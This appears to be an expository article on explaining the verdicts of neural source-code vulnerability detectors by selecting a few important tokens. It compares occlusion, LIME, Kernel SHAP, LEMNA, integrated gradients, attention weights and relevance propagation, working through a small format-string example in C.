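# Explaining a Code Classifier's Decision with a Few Important Tokens

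## What a code classifier reads and what a short explanation must do

A code classifier is a trained model that assigns a label to a piece of source code. Some code classifiers predict who wrote a program or sort programs by the task they perform. The most studied are vulnerability detectors, which label code "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". Since about 2018, most vulnerability detectors in the research literature have been neural networks, which output a label without a reason. An explainer is a method that supplies a reason afterwards by returning the tokens that contributed most to the decision. A token is one unit of source code (an identifier, an operator, a keyword, a constant) at one position in the input. In 2021, Deqing Zou and colleagues described the problem for vulnerability detectors as finding a small group of tokens that together account for a given decision on a given input.

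In *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) reviewed 108 papers, 14 of them on vulnerability detection. They argue that a bare label is often not enough, because a developer has to know why the model flagged a snippet in order to analyse and fix it. Older tools that check code against hand-written rules have less of this difficulty, because the rule that raised the alarm also explains it. For example, the manual page for Klocwork's *SV.TAINTED.FMTSTR* rule shows a short C program and the resulting report that a string read through `fgets` at line 8 can serve as a format string in the call to `fprintf` at line 10. For the same flaw, a neural detector returns a number such as 0.97, and someone then has to work out which parts of the program it depends on.

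### From text to label

Zou and colleagues illustrate the problem with this same kind of flaw. Their example program reads text with `fgets` and hands it to `vfprintf` without a format string. Stripped to its essentials, the pattern takes three lines of C:

```c
char data[100];
fgets(data, 100, stdin);
vfprintf(stdout, data, args);
```

The function `vfprintf` prints text. Its signature in the POSIX Programmer's Manual entry *vfprintf(3p)* shows that the second argument is the format. This is a template whose placeholders, such as `%s`, specify how the function reads the arguments that follow. In these three lines the template is whatever the user typed, so a user who types placeholders can make the program print or overwrite parts of its memory. The non-profit organisation MITRE lists this weakness in its public catalogue. The entry, *Use of Externally-Controlled Format String*, defines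 it as a call to a function that accepts a format string when that string "originates from an external source". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps sample programs with known flaws. NIST's *Test case 79550* pairs the flawed `vfprintf` call with a sound one that supplies a format string, such as `vfprintf(stdout, "%s", args)`.

A lexer, the component that splits text into tokens, turns the three lines into 24 tokens. The last line gives nine: `vfprintf`, `(`, `stdout`, `,`, `data`, `,`, `args`, `)` and `;`. Detectors usually prepare the code before this step. *VulDeePecker* (2018) describes one of the two detectors that Zou and colleagues later set out to explain. This detector gathers the statements that data flow connects to a library call into a unit called a code gadget. It then removes the comments and gives the programmer's own variables and functions neutral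 names. A resulting statement might be `strcpy(VAR5, VAR2);`, which has seven tokens. In the format-string example, `data` would become `VAR1` and `args` would become `VAR2`, while `fgets` and `vfprintf` would keep their names because they are standard library functions.

A neural network computes with numbers, so each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. VulDeePecker gets its vectors from word2vec, a tool that learns a vector for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. The network also needs inputs of equal size, so VulDeePecker pads short gadgets with zeros and cuts long ones down to 50 tokens. To keep the library call, it cuts from the beginning of a gadget that leads up to the call and from the end of a gadget that follows from it.

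The training and test data in *VulDeePecker* hold 6,166,401 tokens in 61,638 gadgets, an average of about 100 per gadget, which is twice what the network reads after that cut. Tokens outside the window cannot influence the decision, so a truthful explanation cannot include them, even when the flaw lies among them. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, found such a case when they rebuilt the detector. In one buffer overflow, truncation removed everything but the size from the code that set up the destination buffer.

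The network is recurrent, meaning it processes the vectors in sequence, here in both directions. Its last layer produces the result. In the related detector of *SySeVR* (2018), the output is a number between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more likely the code is to count as vulnerable. A threshold, commonly 0.5, turns this number into a label.

Both detectors are small by present standards, but later ones process code in much the same way. *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The tokenizer normalises the text, splits it into units, looks up an integer for each unit in a fixed vocabulary, and pads or truncates the sequence. The main difference is in the splitting. Transformer detectors mostly use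 byte pair encoding, which builds units by merging characters that often occur together, so an uncommon name such as `vfprintf` may be split into several fragments. An explainer that scores fragments has to combine the scores before a reader can see which identifier mattered. Many studies add up the scores of a whole line, as Pintore and colleagues do and as *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) does for a range of sequence and graph models.

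### Why the scores belong to tokens

The network receives a few lines of code as thousands of numbers, with a vector for each token position. VulDeePecker has 50 positions, and Warnecke and colleagues used 200 coordinates per token when they rebuilt it, which makes 10,000 numbers per input. SySeVR has 500 positions and 30 coordinates per token, which makes 15,000.

A bag-of-tokens model is high-dimensional for another reason. It ignores order and records only which vocabulary words occur in the input, or how often, so it needs one dimension per word. VulDeePecker's vocabulary has 10,480 words after the renaming, so a bag-of-tokens model on the same data would have 10,480 dimensions, nearly all of them zero for any one gadget. Warnecke and colleagues also studied Drebin+, a malware detector with similar inputs, which has thousands of dimensions for the properties of an Android app. Those dimensions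 at least have names, so an analyst learns something from being told that the permission to send text messages weighed heavily in a verdict.

Coordinate 117 of the vector for `vfprintf` has no meaning of its own. Word2vec training places words with similar surroundings near one another, but it doesn't assign separate coordinates to properties like "prints text" or "takes a pointer", so the information is in the vector as a whole. Changing one coordinate also produces a vector that belongs to no word. Explainers therefore group their results by token. Several compute a contribution for every coordinate, and they can add up the 200 contributions at a position to get one importance score for the token there. When Warnecke and colleagues tested explanations of VulDeePecker by removing tokens, they likewise replaced each token's whole vector with zeros.

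A token at a position is also different from a word in the vocabulary. The word `data` occurs three times in the example, at positions 2, 9 and 20, but only the occurrence at position 20 is used as a format string. A single score for the word would combine its declaration, the harmless step that fills it and its dangerous use. A bag-of-tokens model cannot separate these uses because it receives only the count of three. The difference is greater with VulDeePecker's neutral names, because `VAR1` in one gadget is unrelated to `VAR1` in the next. VulDeePecker's six million tokens are occurrences of about ten thousand words. Feature selection ranks those words over the whole dataset, so it would give `VAR1` one rank for thousands of unrelated variables.

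Cao and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns the prediction for one input, and global if it describes the model's overall behaviour. A list of important tokens is a local explanation. The same detector may rely on position 20 in one program and on an array index in another, so neither program's list describes the detector in general.

### The selection problem

M(x) is the probability that the classifier M returns for the input x, whose tokens are numbered from 1 to n. Given M and x, the selection problem is to find a set S of k positions, with k much smaller than n, whose tokens account for M(x). Zou and colleagues, who write k as gamma, use a heuristic search because there are more than ten billion ways to choose 10 tokens out of 50.

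The words "account for" still need a definition, and there are two natural ones. The tokens in S are sufficient if M gives the same label when only they remain. They are necessary if M gives a different label once they are gone. Consider two lines of the example:

```c
fgets(data, 100, stdin);
vfprintf(stdout, data, args);
```

Suppose a crude detector flags code only if it contains both `fgets` and `vfprintf`. Each name is necessary, because the code is no longer flagged if either is deleted, but neither is sufficient on its own. Now suppose a different detector flags code that contains either name. Each name is then sufficient, because the code is still flagged if only that name is kept. Neither is necessary, because both must be removed before the code is no longer flagged. The explanation for the same two lines of C therefore depends on the detector and on whether the explainer looks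 for necessary or sufficient tokens.

Researchers have pursued both sufficiency and necessity. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) describes existing explainers of vulnerability detectors as typically "factual", meaning that they look for features that contribute to the prediction. The paper instead uses counterfactual explanation, which looks for a change to the input that would reverse the prediction and so comes closer to necessity. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) cites work by Suneja and colleagues that searches directly for a sufficient set by cutting programs down to the minimum of tokens a detector needs to retain its prediction.

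Sufficiency is informative only with a limit on k, because the complete input is always sufficient. Sufficiency and necessity also both depend on the threshold. If removing three tokens lowers M(x) from 0.97 to 0.60, the label stays "vulnerable" and the tokens do not count as necessary, although they clearly affected the probability. Measures of fidelity, the degree to which the selected tokens reflect what the classifier used, therefore often use the probability instead of the label. Removing a token can mean either deleting it and closing the gap or replacing it with a blank vector. Both methods may produce an out-of-distribution input, one so unlike the training data that the classifier's output means little.

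Decisions of "not vulnerable" are harder to explain than alarms. If a detector labels an almost empty input "not vulnerable", an empty set of tokens is already sufficient for that label, and there may be no small set whose removal would make sound code look flawed. Warnecke and colleagues ran into this difficulty with Drebin+ when they altered benign apps at random and checked how often the verdict changed to "malicious". Only 31% of the benign apps had the verdict change in at least one in twenty altered versions. Explainers that learn from such changes had almost none to learn from, and one explainer gave every feature of a benign app a score of zero.

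### Short enough to read, true to the classifier

A list of important tokens must be short, because an analyst can examine only a limited number of items, and it must reflect what the classifier used. Meeting one of these demands is no evidence of meeting the other. Warnecke and colleagues measured the two separately, as descriptive sparsity and descriptive accuracy, and point out that an effective explainer has to satisfy both. Explainers can differ greatly in the length of their lists. For one piece of Android malware in the study, with scores on a common scale and the same cut-off, one explainer marked 14 instructions as relevant and another marked 2,048.

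It is easy to make an explanation short, since anyone can cut a ranking off after ten entries. When Warnecke and colleagues did this with six explainers on VulDeePecker, each explainer produced a different top ten. The lists were equally easy to read, but under any single definition of importance, at most one of them could contain the ten tokens most important to the detector.

An explanation can also be faithful to the classifier and wrong about the code. Suppose a detector flags every program that contains `vfprintf`. The faithful explanation for both its alarm on the example and its false alarm on the repaired version is the single token `vfprintf`. An explainer that picked out `data` at position 20 instead would satisfy a security expert but misreport how the detector made its decision.

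Trained detectors can rely on tokens that have little to do with a program's safety. *SySeVR* traces many missed vulnerabilities to the token `if` and the tokens after it, which often occur in code without vulnerabilities in the training data. An explanation that lists `if` for one of those misses is still correct about the detector. Detectors can also reach a correct label by relying on the wrong tokens. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) shows a function that a token-based detector correctly labeled vulnerable, although the most important features were on lines 2 and 3 and the flaw was in `sprintf` calls on lines 6, 8 and 10. Pintore and colleagues give a newer example with CodeBERT, a transformer trained on code, where lines 3 and 5 drove a correct verdict but the vulnerable line was line 4.

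Such a mismatch has two possible causes. The classifier may have relied on the wrong lines, or the explainer may have misidentified the lines the classifier used. The highlighted lines look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart one has to change the tokens in those lines and check how the classifier's output changes.

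## Scoring tokens one at a time

The simplest change is to delete one token, run the classifier again and note how far the probability falls. The importance score of token i is then

```
score(i) = M(x) − M(x without token i)
```

If deleting a token takes the probability from 0.97 to 0.60, the token scores 0.37. A negative score means the probability rose after the deletion, so the token had been lowering it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the common name for this method, occlusion. Many implementations replace the token with a mask instead of deleting it, so the other tokens keep their positions.

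Occlusion uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works even on a classifier that a company offers only through a web interface. For n tokens, it takes n + 1 runs of the classifier. VulDeePecker's 50-token window requires 51 runs, and the transformer detectors that Pintore and colleagues tested, which read up to 510 tokens of code, require up to 511.

### Two risky calls

Occlusion breaks down when two tokens can stand in for each other. Take again the crude detector that flags code containing either `fgets` or `vfprintf`. Suppose it returns 0.9 if at least one of these two risky calls is present and 0.1 if neither is. The input has 18 tokens:

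```c
fgets(data, 100, stdin);
vfprintf(stdout, data, args);
```

Deleting either `fgets` or `vfprintf` leaves the other in place, so the output stays at 0.9 and both tokens score 0. The other 16 tokens also score 0, so the analyst gets 18 zeros for an alarm that depends entirely on two names. The same problem can also occur in real functions, which often contain several calls that a detector could treat as suspicious.

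A detector that flags code only if both names occur produces the opposite distortion. Deleting either name lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, so each name scores 0.8. The scores add up to 1.6, but deleting both names lowers the output by only 0.8.

### LIME: a linear fit to random deletions

An explainer can catch tokens that stand in for each other if it deletes several at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that does this at random. They named it LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME draws a random number of tokens to keep, picks that many at random, deletes the rest and runs the classifier on what remains. After N such runs it describes each sample by a row of ones and zeros, in which z(i) is 1 if token i survived. It then chooses the weights of a linear model

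```
g(z) = w(0) + w(1)·z(1) + … + w(n)·z(n)
```

so that g(z) comes as close as possible to the classifier's outputs. The weight w(i) is the importance score of token i.

The fit minimises the squared error, with each sample weighted by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the sample's distance from the full input and σ is a width the user sets. Samples that have lost few tokens therefore count most. To keep the list short, LIME first chooses K tokens with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. It then refits their weights by least squares.

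Each explanation requires N runs of the classifier. With N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one by Inception, an image network. Their version for text has one variable per distinct word, so it deletes all occurrences of a word together. On code, this would give both occurrences of `data` in the example the same score, so an explainer for code needs one variable per token position.

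The weights LIME gives the two risky calls depend on σ, which has no obvious right value. Suppose that the samples, once weighted, keep each token half of the time. In the half without `vfprintf`, the presence of `fgets` raises the output by 0.8, and in the other half it adds nothing. The weight of `fgets` is the average, 0.4, and `vfprintf` gets the same. With a smaller σ, the weighted samples might keep each token nine times out of ten. `vfprintf` is then missing from only a tenth of them, and both weights drop to 0.08. As σ shrinks further, LIME approaches occlusion and both weights approach zero, so neither call stands out.

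The linear model can also be wrong about the prediction it is meant to explain. The best fit has weights of 0.4 and a constant term of 0.3, so it predicts 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1 for the full input, but the detector returns 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the classifier is highly non-linear near the input. They suggest measuring the fit's error on the samples and showing it to the user.

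Random sampling is another source of error, so two runs on the same input can rank the tokens differently. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty from sampling.

The deletions also leave code that no programmer would write. A detector trained on complete functions is out of distribution when given half of a C function with brackets and operators missing at random. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, reduce this problem for ordinary text by replacing a word with a random word of the same part of speech. A version for code could swap identifiers for identifiers and operators for operators. However, the replacement can also affect the detector's decision. If `strcpy` replaces `vfprintf`,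 the detector may still flag the function because of `strcpy`.

### Kernel SHAP: equal credit for equal roles

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, are a principled way to divide credit among tokens. A token's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added, taken over all orders of adding the example's tokens one at a time to an empty input. In half of these orders, `fgets` comes before `vfprintf` and raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other half, the output is already 0.9, so adding `fgets` has no effect. The Shapley value of `fgets` is therefore 0.4. `vfprintf` also gets 0.4, and the other 16 tokens get 0. Together with the 0.1 for the empty input, the scores add up to the detector's output of 0.9.

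The general formula, with M(S) for the output when only the tokens in the set S remain, is

```
φ(i) = Σ  |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ·  [ M(S with i) − M(S) ]
```

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain token i. The factor in front of the brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens of S arrive before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a reason to prefer Shapley values to other scores that add up over tokens. They proved that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the output for the empty input sum to M(x). Missingness means that a token absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that a token's score does not fall if the model changes so that the token contributes at least as much as before, whichever other tokens are present.

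They also showed how to get Shapley values from the same kind of regression that LIME uses. Their method, Kernel SHAP, drops the Lasso step and gives a sample that keeps s of the n tokens the weight

```
π(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]
```

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s tokens out of n. In the 18-token example, a sample that keeps one token or 17 tokens has a weight of about 0.056. A sample that keeps nine has about a 13,000th of that. Nearly full and nearly empty inputs matter most because they show most clearly what one token does. The formula gives infinite weight to the full and the empty input, which in practice means that the fit must match the classifier exactly on both. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared this weighting with LIME's exponential one and found that the choice significantly changes how the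 fit divides the credit for non-linear effects.

Computing the scores exactly requires running the classifier on every subset of the tokens, which takes 262,144 runs for the 18 tokens of the example and more than 10¹⁵ for VulDeePecker's window of 50. Kernel SHAP therefore uses a small sample of subsets, and its scores are estimates whose error depends on how many subsets are sampled.

Even exact Shapley values depend on how a missing token is defined. Lundberg and Lee define M(S) as the average output over all inputs that contain the tokens in S, which would require a model of how code continues. The usual shortcut is to treat tokens as independent and fill the gaps from other data or with a fixed value. This assumption of independence fails badly in source code, where an opening bracket almost guarantees a closing one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that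 the correctness of Kernel SHAP depends on how missing features are handled. Two analysts who fill the gaps differently can both compute exact Shapley values but get different lists of important tokens.

For the detector that needs both names, `fgets` contributes 0.8 in the half of the orders where it comes after the other name and nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is again 0.4. The two detectors get identical scores, although either call alone is enough to trigger the first. A list with one number per token can't show this difference, which is a reason to test groups of tokens directly.

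### LEMNA: several lines and tied neighbours

In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed an explainer for security classifiers, many of which are recurrent networks that read long sequences. They objected to LIME's assumptions that the classifier behaves linearly near the input and that features act independently. They also tried SHAP and found it very slow for their applications.

LEMNA creates its samples as LIME does, by blanking random parts of the input, but it fits a mixture of K linear models instead of one:

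```
y = Σ π(k) · ( β(k)·x + ε(k) ),   k = 1 … K
```

Here β(k) holds the coefficients of the k-th linear model, π(k) is its share in the mixture and ε(k) is its error. Expectation-maximisation repeatedly assigns every sample to one of the linear models and refits each model to its assigned samples, until the results barely change. LEMNA picks the linear model that best approximates the classifier around x and ranks the tokens by that model's coefficients.

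A further constraint, the fused lasso, ties neighbours together. In each linear model, the differences between the coefficients of adjacent positions may add up to no more than a limit S:

```
Σ |β(k, j) − β(k, j−1)| ≤ S,   j = 2 … n
```

Adjacent tokens then tend to rise or fall in the ranking together. Guo and colleagues illustrate the aim with a product review, where the explanation should be the phrase "not worth the price" rather than the single word "not".

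Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on two classifiers, neither of which reads source code. One finds where functions begin in compiled programs, and the other detects malicious PDF files. With N = 500 samples and K = 6, an explanation took about ten seconds. The compiled programs came in sequences of up to 200 bytes, so the mixture had up to 1,200 coefficients to fit from 500 samples and relied heavily on the constraint. For these sequences S was 0.0001, so no two coefficients in the same linear model could differ by more than that, and the ranking depended on very small differences. For the PDF files, whose 135 features are largely independent, S was 10,000, which effectively switched the constraint off. They report that the results were not sensitive to the settings.

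The assumption that neighbouring tokens should have similar scores only partly suits source code. `vfprintf` and its arguments are adjacent, but so are brackets and commas, and the constraint raises their scores too. Tokens that depend on each other can also be far apart. A buffer may be declared fifty lines above the call that overflows it, and the fused lasso doesn't link the two.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

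Every method so far judges the classifier by its output for damaged inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions that show the drawback of this. Under "agreement", the scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input. Under "validity", the changed inputs must be similar in kind to the model's training data. Methods that delete tokens tend to fail on validity. Gradient methods use the network's internals and leave the tokens in place, but they tend to fail on agreement.

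A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one coordinate of a token's vector changes very slightly. The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, and a single backward pass through the network gives them for all coordinates of all tokens. Gradient times input multiplies each coordinate by its gradient and adds up the products for the token:

```
score(i) = Σ  x(i, c) · ∂M/∂x(i, c)
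```

The sum runs over the coordinates c of the token's vector. The method takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, however long the input is. The user needs the model's weights, though, so the method can't be used on models that a company offers only through an interface.

The weakness is that a slight change can say little about a deletion. Suppose the network behind the either-or detector adds up the evidence for the two calls and caps the sum:

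```
M = 0.1 + 0.8 · min(1, a + b)
```

Here a is 1 when `fgets` is present and 0 when a blank vector replaces it, and b is defined the same way for `vfprintf`. With both present the sum is 2, well above the cap, so a slight change to a or b has no effect. Both gradients are therefore 0, and both calls score 0, as they did under occlusion. Guo and colleagues call this the problem of zero gradients. It arises wherever part of the network has saturated, meaning its output has levelled off.

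Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, gets around saturation by starting from an uninformative input, the baseline x′. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x and collects the gradients on the way:

```
IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ ∂M( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂x(i) dα,   α from 0 to 1
```

In the example, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 0.8 until they reach 0.5, because their sum is below the cap. After that, both gradients are 0. So each call scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as its Shapley value. The scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the outputs for x and x′. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general.

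A computer replaces the integral with a sum over points along the line, and each point requires one forward and one backward pass. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), the method's inventors found that 20 to 300 points bring the sum within 5% of the true value. The same paper calls the choice of baseline an open research question. For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests vectors of zeros, and Pintore and colleagues mention a sequence of padding tokens.

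Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond*, checked whether a baseline of zeros is neutral for code. They trained eight small models on three tasks. One task was to estimate the probability that two programs are clones, meaning that they do the same thing. A neutral baseline paired with a real program should get a probability near zero. The transformer averaged 0.02, but an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, averaged 0.25 with a wide spread. Integrated gradients for that LSTM would therefore credit the tokens only with the rise from about 0.25, not with the full probability.

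For a vulnerability detector, a baseline with an output near zero works well for explaining alarms, because the scores then account for almost the whole probability. When the verdict is "not vulnerable", the output is also near zero, so the positive and negative scores must nearly cancel. The points along the line are also artificial. For example, the vector halfway between padding and `vfprintf` doesn't correspond to any token, so integrated gradients does not entirely avoid out-of-distribution inputs either.

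### Attention weights

Transformers also compute attention weights, which look like importance scores. In each layer, several attention heads compute how much every token draws on every other token. For token i, a head compares a vector derived from i, the query, with a vector derived from each token j, the key, and turns the results into weights A(i, j) that add up to 1 over all j. An explainer can score token j by adding up the attention it receives from all tokens i across all heads in one layer. CodeBERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one run yields 144 tables of weights with no extra computation. LineVul, a vulnerability detector built on CodeBERT, uses the first layer's attention to point developers to suspicious lines.

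Attention scores depend on the layer they come from. Pintore and colleagues computed scores from the first and last layers of the same detectors and found that the two layers focus on different correlations. The weights also have no sign, so a token with a high weight may have pushed the verdict towards "vulnerable" or away from it. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), which studied vulnerability detection by a language model, shows that this is a practical concern. It ranked attention heads by how differently they behave on vulnerable and safe code, and the top five were all more active on safe code. The paper interprets these heads as detectors of safety patterns, whose absence leads to the verdict "vulnerable". If so, high attention from these heads is evidence that the code is safe, not that it has a flaw.

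The best-known case against attention as explanation, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), predates these detectors. Jain and Wallace tested models on a range of language tasks and found that the learned attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores. They could also find very different weights that left the prediction the same, so the learned weights cannot be the only possible explanation for it. The first finding is weaker evidence, since gradients can be zero for tokens that matter.

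Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a diagnostic that reuses the frozen weights of a trained model. The artificial weights performed poorly on the diagnostic even where they had left the prediction unchanged. This suggests that the learned weights carry information that the artificial ones lack, but it does not show that the most attended tokens are the most important. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) therefore questions using attention to measure token importance when gradients and similar methods exist for that purpose.

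Results on current language models complicate that argument. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) ranked the input tokens of Llama-3.1-8B with several methods, then replaced the vectors of either the top tokens or all the others with zeros. A ranking gets a high combined score if the model still answers correctly when only the top tokens are kept and fails when they are removed. On questions about a passage of text, attention averaged over the model scored 72.4, integrated gradients 61.6, gradient times input 29.2 and a random ranking 1.8. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, attention and integrated gradients were nearly level at 11.5 and 11.1. Plain attention is a stronger competitor than the debate of 2019 suggests, at least by this measure.

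The faithfulness measure is also in doubt, because its result depends on how the tester removes the tokens. *ICE* (2026) found this when it compared attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Both studies used ordinary text, such as reviews and news, not code. Attention might do worse on code, where brackets and separators are common. Pintore and colleagues note that syntactic structure and position can bias attention in vulnerability detectors.

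### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Attention weights reflect only part of a transformer's computation, because they leave out the layers between attention steps that also transform each token's vector. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the whole computation. It starts with the output, usually the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability), divides this amount among the units of the layer below, and repeats the step until it reaches the input tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the guiding principle as conservation, meaning that the contributions in every layer should sum to the logit.

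LRP has a separate rule for each type of layer. Where a unit adds up its inputs, LRP divides the unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a sum of 4, a relevance of 0.8 becomes 0.6 and 0.2. A function that acts on one number at a time, such as the cap in the two-call example, passes its relevance down unchanged, so saturation does not erase the scores. In that example, the addition below the cap splits the relevance equally between `fgets` and `vfprintf`.

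LRP needs extra rules for transformers, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024 as AttnLRP. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) explains what such rules have to handle. An attention head multiplies its weights by the tokens' value vectors, so the relevance has to be divided between the two factors. The softmax, the function that makes the weights add up to 1, cannot pass relevance down unchanged, because each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs. AttnLRP approximates it by a linear function around its current input. Normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors, pass relevance through. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that some early implementations for transformers applied LRP only inside the attention blocks, leaving out much of the network.

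AttnLRP takes little compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes it in one backward pass, as gradient times input with modified gradients. The main practical difficulty is that a new architecture may contain a layer that no AttnLRP rule covers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses this by working through the graph of elementary operations that the training software records for any network.

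Conservation is hard to achieve in practice. Jantsch and colleagues developed a related method that treats the softmax as AttnLRP does, and measured how far its token scores were from adding up to the logit. The normalised error was 0.73, against 1.01 for gradient times input. The token ranking can still be useful, and theirs had the best combined score on all three tasks they tested. But an analyst should not read a token's score as a fixed percentage of the decision.

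When a language model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the code influences the verdict partly through that reasoning, and a method that traces the verdict directly back to the code can miss this influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links each generated token to the tokens that influenced it and follows the links back to the prompt. This method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, on two sets of questions with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 8 billion parameters. The tests covered general questions and mathematics, so it is unclear how well the method works for verdicts on code.

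### From fragments to identifiers, lines and statements

When a transformer splits an identifier into fragments, explainers usually add up the fragments' scores. This is reasonable for integrated gradients because the total stays the same, but the results of methods that delete tokens can depend on how the tokenizer splits a name.

Suppose the tokenizer splits `vfprintf` into three fragments and leaves `fgets` whole, and the either-or detector recognises `vfprintf` only if all three fragments are present. In a random order of these four units, `fgets` raises the output unless all three fragments come before it, which happens in a quarter of the orders. Its Shapley value is now 0.8 × ¾ = 0.6, and the three fragments share the remaining 0.2. Their total makes `vfprintf` appear a third as important as `fgets`, although the detector treats the two calls alike. If the explainer deletes and restores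 whole identifiers instead, both calls score 0.4 again.

Summing token scores over each line, as Pintore and colleagues do, has a different bias because it doesn't correct for length. If every token in a function has a background score of 0.01, a harmless line of 20 tokens gets 0.20. A line of four tokens, one of which scores 0.12, gets only 0.15 and ranks below it. Attention is especially prone to this bias because its weights are never negative, so an extra token can't lower the sum. Signed scores can partly cancel, which can hide a line where two tokens have large scores of opposite sign. Pintore and colleagues also tried summing absolute values and got very similar results.

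Dividing a line's total score by its number of tokens removes the bias toward long lines but favors short ones, since a single important token raises the average less in a long line. Taking the highest token score in each line avoids both effects, but it gives low scores to lines where many tokens each contribute a little. A study that ranks lines should therefore state which rule it used.

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, score larger units from the start. They argue that developers do not think about code one token at a time and find scattered highlighted fragments hard to interpret. In their technique, FeatureSHAP, a splitter divides the input into units, a modifier removes some of them, and a comparator measures how similar the model's new output is to the original. FeatureSHAP then estimates a Shapley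 value for each unit. For source code, the splitter uses a parser to separate a method's declaration from its top-level statements.

Grouping tokens into larger units makes Shapley values practical to compute. Vitale and colleagues give the example of 200 tokens that form eight units, which reduces the number of subsets from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. The two-line example has two units and four subsets, and each line would score 0.4. However, larger units make the explanation less detailed. A loop that contains most of a function counts as one top-level statement, so a developer learns little from its high score about where to look.

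They tested FeatureSHAP on Qwen2.5-Coder, in sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and on GPT-4.1-nano. The tasks were writing code from a description and summarising code in words. The method would carry over easily to classification, because the comparator could measure the change in M(x). In a survey of 37 people from the team's academic network, participants found the explanations meaningful and helpful for judging a model's output.

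The main technical test inserted an irrelevant sentence into the input, such as one about zebras that navigate caves. Vitale and colleagues kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same, and checked whether the sentence scored near zero. FeatureSHAP consistently gave it such a score, and did better than random scores and scores assigned by a language model. This is a sensible check for nonsense sentences. But an unchanged output would be too weak as a general definition of irrelevance, because it is the criterion that occlusion uses. By that criterion, `fgets` and `vfprintf` are each irrelevant to the either-or detector.

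## Searching for tokens that act together

Occlusion gives both calls in the either-or detector a score of zero because it never deletes them together. An explainer that deletes groups of tokens can compare the effect of a group with the effects of its members. If drop(S) is the fall in the classifier's output when the explainer deletes the tokens in S, a simple measure of the association between tokens i and j is

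```
drop(S) = M(x) − M(x without S)
association(i, j) = drop({i, j}) − drop({i}) − drop({j})
```

A value of zero means that the two effects add up. For the either-or detector, deleting `fgets` or `vfprintf` alone changes nothing and deleting both lowers the output by 0.8, so the association is 0.8. For the detector that needs both names, deleting either one lowers the output by 0.8, and so does deleting both, so the association is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.8. The association therefore distinguishes the two detectors, which Shapley values could not do.

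The same problem occurs in ordinary language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" separate credit for the positive classification, although the praise comes from the two words together.

Zou and colleagues designed their explainer for vulnerability detectors around such combinations, which are hard to find because there are so many to test. An input of 100 tokens has only 4,950 pairs, but it has 75,287,520 sets of five. At a thousandth of a second per run, a detector could test all the pairs in about five seconds, but the sets of five would take almost 21 hours and the sets of ten more than 500 years.

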